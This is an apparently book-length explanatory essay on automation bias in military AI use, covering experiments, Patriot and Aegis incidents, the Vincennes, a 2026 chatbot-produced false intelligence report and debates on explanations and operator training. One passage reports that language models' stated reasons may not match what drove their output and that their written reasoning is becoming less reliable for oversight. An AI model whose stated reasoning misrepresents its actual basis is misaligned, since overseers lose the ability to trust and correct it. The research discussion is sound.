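Trust is an attitude towards a machine, while reliance is acting on its output. People can rely on a machine without trusting it much. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software could predict behaviour. They still preferred to use it because it made their decisions less risky for themselves. An analyst with no time to check a target list also relies on it, whatever they think of it.

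Over-reliance means following a machine when it is wrong. In the formula for human-AI pairs, this lowers *q*, the share of wrong outputs a person corrects. Under-reliance means overruling the machine when it is right, which lowers *p*, the share of right outputs the person accepts. Calibrated reliance keeps both *p* and *q* high. Telling people to be more suspicious may not achieve this, because a reviewer who rejects more of everything raises *q* but lowers *p*.

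Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which a person goes along with a machine even when other available evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into two kinds of error. For example, an analyst who approves a strike on a clinic because the software labelled it a barracks makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a rocket launcher because the software drew no box around it makes an error of omission.

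Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, in which people don't look at available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. If people have no reasonable chance to check, the researchers don't call it bias. They apply this to Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, and argue that if analysts had only seconds per target, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system rather than from the analysts' bias. The distinction matters because when an analyst has only 20 seconds, adding reviewers might help but improving the interface can't.

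### Why people stop checking

If a tool is wrong once in 200 outputs and an analyst reads 50 outputs a day, the analyst will see one error every four working days on average. If each check takes two minutes, checking every output takes 100 minutes a day, or six hours and 40 minutes for every error. The table compares this tool with a worse one and a better one.

| Tool is wrong | Errors the analyst meets | Chance of no errors in the first five days | Checking time per error |
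|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 outputs | 2.5 a day | Almost none | 40 minutes |
| Once in 200 | One every 4 days | 29% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Once in 2,000 | One every 40 days | 88% | 67 hours |

On most days, every check confirms the tool's output. The analyst comes to expect that checking will change nothing and begins to skim. The analyst then misses errors, which look like correct answers unless somebody discovers them later. The tool therefore seems more accurate than it is, which encourages more skimming. An analyst who catches half of the middle tool's errors notices one every eight working days.

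Skimming can seem sensible to each analyst but endanger the force as a whole, because a thousand analysts using the middle tool would receive 250 wrong outputs a day.

Time pressure makes this worse, because accepting an output takes one click and checking it takes minutes, so checking is the easiest step to cut when the queue grows. Pressure may also make each mistake more serious. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the pathologists gave up their own judgement for the AI's, and in 38 of those the change made the answer worse. Under time pressure, these harmful changes were no more frequent, but they reduced accuracy more. Because the pathologists had already made their own assessments, the experiment can't show how often people in a hurry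 skip making one.

Language models add a further difficulty because their fluent output can hide its sources. When a vision program draws a box around a vehicle, the analyst can at least look at the picture. A paragraph from a chatbot may combine an intercepted message, a newspaper article and a made-up claim in the same confident prose. A well-organised report full of exact details is usually a sign that a human author did some work, but it isn't when the author is a chatbot.

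Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites Wharton researchers who found that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results, and rely on them even when they know the answer is wrong. It also cites Princeton researchers who found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth.

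Finally, people usually have to justify rejecting a machine's output, but not accepting it. An officer who approves a recommended target can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong, while one who rejects it may have to explain the decision to a superior and may be blamed if the target later fires on friendly troops. Officers can therefore rely too much on a tool even when they see its faults clearly, just as the Canadian judges used software they doubted.

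### What the experiments found

Automation bias was already evident in a 1992 flight-simulator experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite. Pilots using an automated checklist received an instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

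People's background in AI (a mixture of knowledge, familiarity and experience) affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. Those with the least background changed their answers 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice.

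The figures are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem, because they count good and bad changes alike. The experts' 16 percent could reflect better judgement or too little reliance. The experiment also took place before chatbots spread through offices and armed forces, so many people who had little background in 2023 may now be near the peak.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied decisions with deadlier stakes and gave participants uninformative advice. In two simulated drone missions, with 135 and 423 participants, people saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether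 to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent, which is below chance, in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. People deferred to a talking humanoid 68 percent of the time and to a machine that answered in a text box 65 percent of the time.

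These reversals were understandable, because participants never learned whether they had been right, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as more capable than themselves. If their mistakes were independent, a person who is right 72 percent of the time would disagree with a machine that is right 90 percent of the time in about four rounds out of 12. The random robot disagreed in about six. Few people would notice that difference, so participants had almost no way to discover that the robot was useless. Analysts have the same problem judging a machine's advice if they never find out who was in a building.

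Holbrook and colleagues recruited students and members of the public, and point out that their task was nothing like real targeting. There is less evidence about military personnel. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work in a simulated command centre for three months, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then chose one of five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing civilians, and the cadet chose again. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and the cadet made a final choice.

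Thirty cadets (48 percent) changed their choices after the first recommendation, and the robot and the human were about equally persuasive. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original choice. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The dilemma also had no right answer, so the changes don't count as over-reliance. But they are a reason for caution about using software to weigh civilian deaths, which requires moral trust as well as trust in performance.

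In other settings, people have given AI more weight than a human adviser. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2024 game in which some players thought their partner was very likely to let them down. Of those players, 6 percent cooperated without advice, but 44 percent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. None of these experiments measured how often trained targeting staff accept false targets, which is what a headquarters would most need to know.

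### Patriot and Aegis

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides its own missiles to intercept them. The Navy's Aegis system does much the same from ships. Both systems can leave the crew to identify radar tracks, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire automatically unless someone intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the two services developed very different habits in using similar systems.

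The US Army's 2002 guidance for the Patriot missile system made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the Army's training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system.

In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified track, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the error. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, operators followed the system's classification even after seeing that some of its displays were wrong, which fits their definition of strong automation bias. The bias was only one of the causes. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed the system's displays, software and operating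 procedures.

The Navy encouraged more doubt. Several sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do it manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look. But it also said that they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came, so even a crew trained to doubt its equipment could shoot at a friendly aircraft.

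The comparison shows that doctrine and training can change how people use a machine. It doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer, because Kahn and colleagues don't compare how many targets each system engaged or how many mistakes its crews made.

### The Vincennes

In the Navy's worst accident with Aegis, the crew's reports contradicted the system, which was working correctly. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Aegis data showed a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

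Kahn and colleagues treat this as a bias against the automation. The effect was under-reliance, since the crew acted against correct data. But in Kahn and colleagues' own account, the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing, which is different from seeing it and disbelieving it. More trust in Aegis would have done little to help sailors who misread it. A clearer display, or someone assigned only to read out the altitude, might have helped.

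The Patriot crews accepted an incorrect identification, while the *Vincennes* crew missed a correct one. A general instruction to trust machines less, or to trust them more, could have prevented at most one of these failures.

### The report about the Chinese ship

A false intelligence report from spring 2026 nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) based their CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, on four anonymous sources.

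In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) writes that a Special Operations Command analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then also used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made it look like any other finished report.

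According to a passage from CNN in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials caught the error just before the operation was due to begin, as armed personnel were getting ready to board. They looked more closely at the report, found that AI had helped to produce it, and called the operation off.

CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Keating notes that it is also unclear how the error came to light. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

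Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, depending on whether the analyst could easily have found evidence that contradicted the chatbot, such as the manifest itself. The label fits the officers who planned the boarding less well because, as far as they knew, they were relying on a colleague. Warning them about automation bias would have done little good, since they had no indication that automation was involved.

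The simplest response would be to mark which statements in a report came from AI and link each one to its source. This adds to the author's work, and secrecy rules may prevent some readers from opening the links. If nearly every report carries these marks, readers will also stop noticing them. Schuler reports that US military and intelligence organisations still have no single standard for verifying information that AI produces.

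### Remedies and their costs

Interfaces can display a confidence level for each output, so that people know which ones to check. Suppose a tool is wrong once in 200 outputs and marks five of an analyst's 50 daily outputs as doubtful. If those five contain 60 percent of its errors, about one doubtful output in 33 is wrong. Checking only the doubtful outputs takes ten minutes a day instead of the 100 needed to check all 50, and the analyst finds errors often enough to stay interested. But the other 40 percent of errors pass unchecked, about one every ten working days.

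The confidence figures also have to be accurate under wartime conditions. Outputs marked 90 percent should be right nine times in ten, even in bad weather or when the enemy is using decoys.

Giving people more information can backfire. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which people trusted an automated aid more after being told why it might fail, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Kahn and colleagues report that when Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, the flight system produced so many alerts that the crew struggled to understand what was happening.

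Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice, though this doesn't always stop them from deferring to it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think for themselves reduced over-reliance. But the participants in their own experiments also decided first, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed.

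If the software stores the answers people give before and after seeing the tool's advice, the headquarters can later count how often they abandoned a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one, provided it learns which answers were correct. However, deciding independently first uses up most of the time the tool was supposed to save. At ten minutes each, independent decisions on 50 outputs would take more than eight hours, while hiding the advice for only five randomly chosen outputs would take 50 minutes. The method also doesn't work when the tool's task is to find things, because nobody can give an opinion on a vehicle they haven't noticed.

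After a person has used a tool for months, it may influence their answers even before they see its output. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has picked up a tool's errors may therefore agree with it when both are wrong.

A second independent source avoids this problem. Something close to this saved the Chinese ship, when officials went back to the intelligence behind the report instead of judging how convincing the report sounded. A second check of the same material may only repeat the first one's mistake, as with the reviews of the school in Minab. A separate source might mean sending an aircraft or asking an ally, which takes time and may reveal what the force is interested in. Sometimes no other source exists. The Aegis manual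 advised getting more aircraft to look at the contact, but its instruction for when there was no time shows how quickly that option can become unavailable.

A headquarters could also plant known errors among the real outputs. Planting one a day would expose the analyst in the example to five times as many errors and show how many of the planted ones the analyst catches. Someone would have to make sure that a planted target never reached a pilot. The analyst might also become too suspicious. With a tool this accurate, overruling just 1 percent of its correct outputs creates about two mistakes for every one the tool makes.

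A force could require a written reason for accepting an output as well as for rejecting it, so that both are equally demanding. Jovchevski and colleagues favour design tools that add this sort of "epistemic friction", or deliberate obstacles to accepting an output without thought. But friction slows everyone down, and people under pressure will probably paste in the same reason every time.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that such efforts come too late because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It recommends certifying systems before the military awards a contract, so that officials can see when a system is likely to fail. Certification would help with confidence figures and confusing displays, which operators can't fix themselves. But the Army and Navy treated their crews' judgement very differently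 when using similar machines, Patriot and Aegis, which suggests that design determines less than ARI claims. A commander could still make automatic fire the default on a certified system, or give each reviewer only 20 seconds.

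## What operators need to understand about their AI tools

Checking an AI tool's output does little good if the operator doesn't know how the tool tends to fail. Hepworth and colleagues write that government policies on responsible AI generally call for systems that are explainable and traceable. Nobody can find out why the largest models produced a particular output, although these policies seem to imply that an operator could.

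A large model turns its input into an output through billions of arithmetic steps, using numbers set during training. Engineers can inspect every number and still be unable to explain why the model labelled a truck as a missile launcher. Wood expects that many existing systems may never become transparent and that more advanced ones will be even harder to follow. For an operator, understanding a tool therefore has to mean being able to predict when it will probably be right, notice when it probably isn't, and know what to check.

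### Four kinds of knowledge

An operator can know four different things about a tool:

- what it is for, including the jobs nobody built it to do
- how well it performs, and in which conditions it fails
- what data it rests on, and how old they are
- how it arrives at an output

Knowing what a tool is for keeps people from expecting too much of it. In the raid on al-Baghdadi, Maven could detect a vehicle, but determining whether the people inside were hostile required other evidence.

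Performance figures are most useful when they are broken down by conditions. In early 2024, snow cut Maven's accuracy at recognising tanks by more than half, so an analyst who knew only the overall figure would have greatly overestimated its accuracy in snow.

In the Minab case, a reviewer who knew the age of the school's data entry would have had a reason to look at recent pictures. Knowing how the software worked would have added little.

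Knowing how a tool produces its output helps when its method is at fault. One of the US Air Force's experimental planning tools proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. An officer who knows those weapons would reject the plan without knowing anything about the software, but one who also knew that the software ignored weather would distrust its other plans for that day. These cases are too few to show how common each kind of error is, but they suggest that operators who know a tool's data and track record can catch mistakes they would miss if they knew only its method.

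### Whether an operator must be able to explain an output

It seems reasonable that nobody should act on an output they can't explain, especially if acting means killing someone, as long as explaining doesn't mean tracing the model's calculation. If it did, nobody could use a large model, however reliable it had proved.

A rule that operators must be able to explain an output is easy to follow but offers little protection if they only have to repeat the reason on the screen. A reviewer in the Minab case could have correctly explained that the database listed the building as a naval facility, and the output would still have been false.

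A better requirement is for the officer to have evidence that the output is true, such as a recent picture or a report from another sensor. This also fits the law of war, which requires the officer to judge the building, and an explanation of the software can't replace that judgement.

The amount of evidence operators need before acting on an AI tool's output should depend on the action. A crew that points a drone's camera at an unexplained detection risks only a little time and fuel. The crew of a ship with a missile 40 seconds away has to rely on tests that others carried out beforehand. A high ranking from the software isn't enough to justify a strike planned days ahead.

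### What a machine should show its operator

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the best-known model of what a machine should display. Each of the model's three levels supports one part of situation awareness: noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

Suppose software recommends that a reconnaissance drone reach a bridge through a valley to the north, when it could fly straight there.

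Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goal and plan. The screen shows the drone's position, a battery at 80 percent, the bridge and the northern route. The operator can see at once if the software has picked the wrong bridge.

Level 2 adds the reasons and the constraints behind them. The direct route is six kilometres shorter, but it passes an enemy radar. An operator who has just heard that the radar was destroyed can tell the software to ignore it and send the drone straight to the bridge. Without this explanation, the operator might have accepted an unnecessary detour.

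Level 3 adds the machine's predictions and how uncertain they are. The drone should arrive in 25 minutes with 35 percent of its battery left, and it has an 85 percent chance of avoiding detection. Most of the uncertainty comes from the wind and from the radar's position, which nobody has confirmed for nine hours. The operator might wait for a newer report or keep a second drone ready.

Even the full display can mislead, because it would look the same if the enemy had moved another radar into the valley overnight and nobody had reported it. Only tests or past missions can show whether the 85 percent figure is accurate.

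The model also assumes that the machine's stated reasons are its real ones. A simple route planner adds up distance, fuel and exposure to radar using rules a programmer wrote, so it can show the actual calculation. When a language model gives a reason, it is producing more text, which may not match what led to its recommendation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the reasoning that models write out is becoming less reliable for overseeing them.

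### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

In most recent experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept advice but no better at spotting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. All of them received advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time, and half also received written explanations. The explanations raised acceptance of right advice (*p* in the formula for human-AI pairs) from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode wrong advice (*q*) 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

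Half of the participants also saw two separate verdicts from the AI, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. Disagreement between the two didn't change people's decisions, although the researchers had expected it to make them more cautious. Agreement made people more likely to follow the AI, even though the researchers had chosen cars for which it was wrong just as often when the verdicts agreed as when they disagreed. Across all the cars, the extra verdicts led people to accept right advice more often (74.7 percent, compared with 69.8 percent without them) but to override wrong advice less often (35.8 percent, compared with 41.9 percent).

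If people reviewed 1,000 outputs, 750 of them right, those changes would lead them to accept about 37 more right outputs and 15 more wrong ones. That looks like an improvement if all mistakes count equally. But if the outputs were targets, and a wrong strike were more than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrongly rejected target, the display would do more harm than good.

Participants in the four versions of the experiment were right between 62 and 67 percent of the time, and would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI. Their trust in agreement was understandable, since two sources that agree are usually more reliable than one.

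In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), from the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, had 320 people predict either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. A language model supplied predictions, with or without explanations. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but they were no more accurate. A further analysis suggested that their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, even though they were told after each answer whether it was correct.

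An Australian experiment came closer to military work. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), 73 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of a series of missions, with advice that was right 80 percent of the time. A fuller display, which added the adviser's reasoning and projections, raised acceptance of right advice from 88 to 92 percent. It did not help students reject wrong advice, although it showed evidence of the adviser's mistakes. For example, if the adviser had overlooked rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. When students could choose the display, they asked for the fuller one on only 39 percent of missions.

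A second experiment also found no gain in accuracy. However, when the researchers pooled their data with data from their earlier studies of the same task, fuller displays improved accuracy and sped up decisions. Explanations can therefore help, but an armed force can't assume that a particular display will.

Some older studies of the three-level model were more encouraging. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes one in which college students reviewed plans for uncrewed vehicles. They were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when they saw all three levels, and they took no longer to decide. In a repeat of the study, people again performed best with the fullest display, but they needed more time.

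The same review describes an experiment in which software suggested route changes to people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. Giving a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", made participants less likely to accept changes without thinking. Adding how long ago the information had arrived ("1 hour") removed the benefit, perhaps because participants were unsure what the number implied. Reviewers in Minab most needed to know the age of the data, so a display may have to show what the age means, for example that fog reports usually go out of date after 30 minutes.

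Explanations seem more useful when they give people something to check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let users open the analysis behind a chatbot's claims. People who had these citations judged wrong claims to be less accurate than did people who saw computer code or no explanation. The experiment did not measure whether people acted on the claims. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, explanations that pointed to particular evidence did not increase reliance on wrong advice. The researchers warned that selective evidence could still be very persuasive.

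A confidence figure gives people less to check than an explanation of the machine's reasoning does. In an uncrewed-vehicle task, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that showing the machine's reasoning helped people use its advice, but showing its confidence did not.

### What language models add

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its mistakes are of a known kind. A language model's output can include references to a regiment, a map location or a quotation that doesn't exist, because the model generates text that is likely to follow from what came before, whether or not it is true. The operator therefore needs to know whether a statement came from a document the software retrieved or only from the model.

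Operators can't tell whether a model's claim is supported if it gives no sources. Links to sources help only if somebody opens them, because a model can cite a real document that doesn't support its claim.

A model's answer can also change with the wording of a question. Marusich and colleagues gave their model the same facts about 58 adults and 58 students, and changed only the final instruction, which asked for a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The prediction changed for two of the adults and three of the students. Some of these changes may have been random, because the researchers' settings allowed a little variation between runs.

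An officer can use this weakness by asking an important question in two different ways. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. Matching answers are only weak reassurance, because the model's predictions about adults stayed the same in 97 percent of cases but were right only 72 to 76 percent of the time.

The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But a new model can be better on average and still be worse at a task that an operator has learned to trust the old one with.

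### Who needs to know what

No operator can know everything about a tool, and most don't need to. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) divide the people around a military AI system into developers, users and integrators. Integrators fit the system into an organisation's existing software and procedures. They also tell developers what users need and explain to users what the output means. Testers, commanders and legal advisers also need some of this knowledge.

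| Role | What this person needs to know | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the training data left out, and what each update changed | Nobody learns that the model saw few pictures of snow |
| Integrator | Which databases feed the tool, and how often they change | Users assume that a correction in one system reaches the others |
| Tester | Error rates for each kind of terrain, weather and target | One average hides the conditions in which the tool fails |
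| Operator | What the tool is for, today's conditions, and how to check an output | People use the tool where nobody has tested it |
| Commander | What the tool can't do, and how costly its mistakes would be | The pace of work leaves no time for checks |
| Legal adviser | What evidence supports a recommendation | A complete-looking file passes review with a false claim in it |

Even if each of these people works carefully, the operator may not learn about a tool's limits. Suppose a developer notes on page 60 of a manual that a vehicle detector was trained on few pictures of snow. The tester tries it in a desert, where the force expects to fight, and reports that it is right 90 percent of the time. The integrator connects it to the targeting software and passes on that figure. A year later the force moves north. The commander remembers the 90 percent figure, the legal adviser assumes that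 somebody has tested the detector in winter, and the operator assumes that headquarters wouldn't have issued a tool that didn't work there. Nobody has made a false statement, but the only person who wrote down the problem is the developer, who works for a company thousands of miles away.

Müller and colleagues give an example from 2025, when senior US officials discussed an attack in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. One official's phone had stored a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The app's encryption worked, and nobody hacked it. But the officials were using an ordinary phone and a public app without an integrator, whose job would have included asking how the phone added contacts.

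They also point out that some failures never become visible. The sender of a coded message may discover that the code has failed if an enemy reads the message and acts on it. But if a government starts a war partly on an AI system's advice, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. Users who don't know they made a mistake can't report it to the developers.

A force could give each tool a short record that lists its test conditions, the dates of its data, its latest changes and the person responsible for each entry. Keeping these records current would take a lot of work. If the Pentagon replaces its models as often as its "AI-first" strategy implies, testers might have to repeat much of their testing every few months.

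Commanders can't leave all of this knowledge to specialists. *Trust in AI*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, says commanders must understand enough about artificial teammates to challenge them as well as work with them. For example, a commander can ask whether anyone has tested a detector in snow without knowing how it processes pixels.

### Testing instead of explaining

Wood thinks armed forces put too much hope in explanations. Software that explains a system's behaviour can be as opaque as the system itself, and operators then have to decide whether to trust the explanation too. A wrong explanation may damage trust more than having none, since without one people at least know they must judge for themselves. Wood puts more weight on testing and familiarity, but doesn't reject explanations altogether.

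Testing also shows roughly how often a tool is wrong, which a fluent explanation of its reasoning can't do. If a tool makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its error rate in those conditions is probably below 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

The weakness of this argument is that an enemy, unlike snow, can deliberately change the conditions to fool a detector. Once enemy soldiers learn that it recognises missile launchers by their shape, they can hide real launchers under nets and build wooden ones for it to find. Three hundred successful trials without nets or wooden launchers don't show how it will perform against them.

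Some knowledge of how the tool works is useful here, mainly to developers and testers. They may be unable to trace how the detector produced a single output, but if experiments show that it depends heavily on shape, they know which decoys to try next. Operators can help by checking a sample of outputs against independent evidence. If a detector is normally right 90 percent of the time, about two outputs in a sample of 20 should be wrong. Seven or more errors would occur by chance in only about one in 400 such samples, so they would strongly suggest that something had changed.

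The sample can't show what has changed, and collecting it may take aircraft or analysts away from other work. An enemy might also introduce a new decoy before the testers have dealt with the last one. Until the testers catch up, the commander has to decide whether to restrict the tool, add more checks or stop using it.

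## How operators are trained, and what training achieves

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that says states should train everyone who uses such systems or approves their use. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the training should let people understand a system's capabilities and limitations and judge when to use it, and should reduce the risk of automation bias.

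Three kinds of training could help operators work with AI. General AI literacy covers what AI can do and how it goes wrong. System training teaches people to use one tool. In joint training, people practise with the machine they will work with, under realistic conditions and often alongside the rest of their team.

### What armed forces require and what they deliver

The US Marine Corps has ordered all Marines, including reservists, to complete a basic AI course by 31 December 2026. According to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year’s end* (2026), the 45-minute online course aims to build awareness rather than technical expertise, through interview-style segments in which experts discuss AI concepts, practical uses and responsible use. Intermediate and advanced courses are in development.

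Training for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, is free and covers all its chatbots. Hegseth told every member of the department to "log in, learn it" and use AI every day, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. When the portal opened, a reservist told DefenseScoop he was surprised by how little information he had received. Even people who had already used language models for military work wanted a training programme like those for other equipment.

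The Department of War designed its sessions to "build confidence in using AI". Greater confidence will probably get more people to use the portal, but it could make them worse at checking the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if they had a more favourable view of AI or if making a correction took extra effort.

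The US Army gives much deeper training to a small number of specialists. It has created a career field for AI officers, called 49B, and planned to move the first volunteers into it by the end of September 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*. These officers receive graduate-level training and practise building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* (2025) also describes a new field for robotics warrant officers, who bring technical expertise to combat units. The warrant officers study uncrewed systems, how to counter them, networking, software, electronic warfare and AI.

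These specialists can tell an operator that a detector performs badly in snow, but they won't be present for most of the operator's decisions. The Marine course reaches everyone but is too short and general to cover the weaknesses of a particular targeting system. The declaration's standard is most urgent for people between these two groups, such as the analyst who confirms a target in Maven and the officer who approves the strike. Many of them began using Maven before the armed services had formal training for it.

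### Whether AI literacy helps people catch mistakes

The most direct test of AI-trained people comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Half could consult sound advice from ChatGPT, while the rest could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

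The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 percent and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did not affect the second group's scores in the three cases where its advice was sound, they lowered its scores by about 28 points in the other three.

The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger loss. But the training lasted about 27 times as long as the Marine Corps course, and the doctors still often followed bad advice.

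KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement from a Saudi university, credits an AI literacy programme with raising doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. The trial appears to be the one Akhtar (2025) registered in advance in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*. In that trial, every doctor received at least ten hours of training, and the researchers compared those who could use ChatGPT with those who couldn't. If this is the same trial, the 27.5 points measure the benefit of ChatGPT to trained doctors, and the benefit of the training remains unknown.

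The closest evidence on military personnel comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025, 236 cadets did the same aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had given to adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the earlier participants.

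The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when they described it as still being tested (4.6 percent). The comparison group made almost no distinction between the two descriptions.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI and military decisions, but this comparison can't show that the teaching caused their advantage. The cadets were already better than the comparison group in practice rounds (77 percent correct, compared with 52 percent), and they took part three years later. In the statistical model, people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets' advantage may therefore come from something else, such as motivation or general military training.

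It is also unclear whether the cadets were any better at accepting correct advice. Both groups did not switch to it in about 45 percent of trials, but judging by the number of trials, this figure probably includes people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. Training can make people too suspicious. *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education*, a review of medical teaching, reports that warnings about AI errors sometimes led students to discount correct suggestions.

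Being good at the underlying task may protect people from automation bias more than knowing about AI does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* studied 20 trainee radiologists and found that the odds of automation bias among the more advanced trainees were about a tenth of those among the less advanced. The sample is very small, but the result makes sense because a radiologist who can read a scan has a way to see that the AI is wrong. Similarly, Ryseff (2024) says in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* that when people don't know how to reach the right answer, an explanation mostly just makes the AI seem thorough to them.

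### Practising with the machine

Working with an autonomous machine also takes skills such as communication and coordination, both listed in a 2026 review by Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026), in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, investigates whether people can learn such teamwork skills efficiently. An earlier experiment suggests that the choice of skills to teach matters a great deal.

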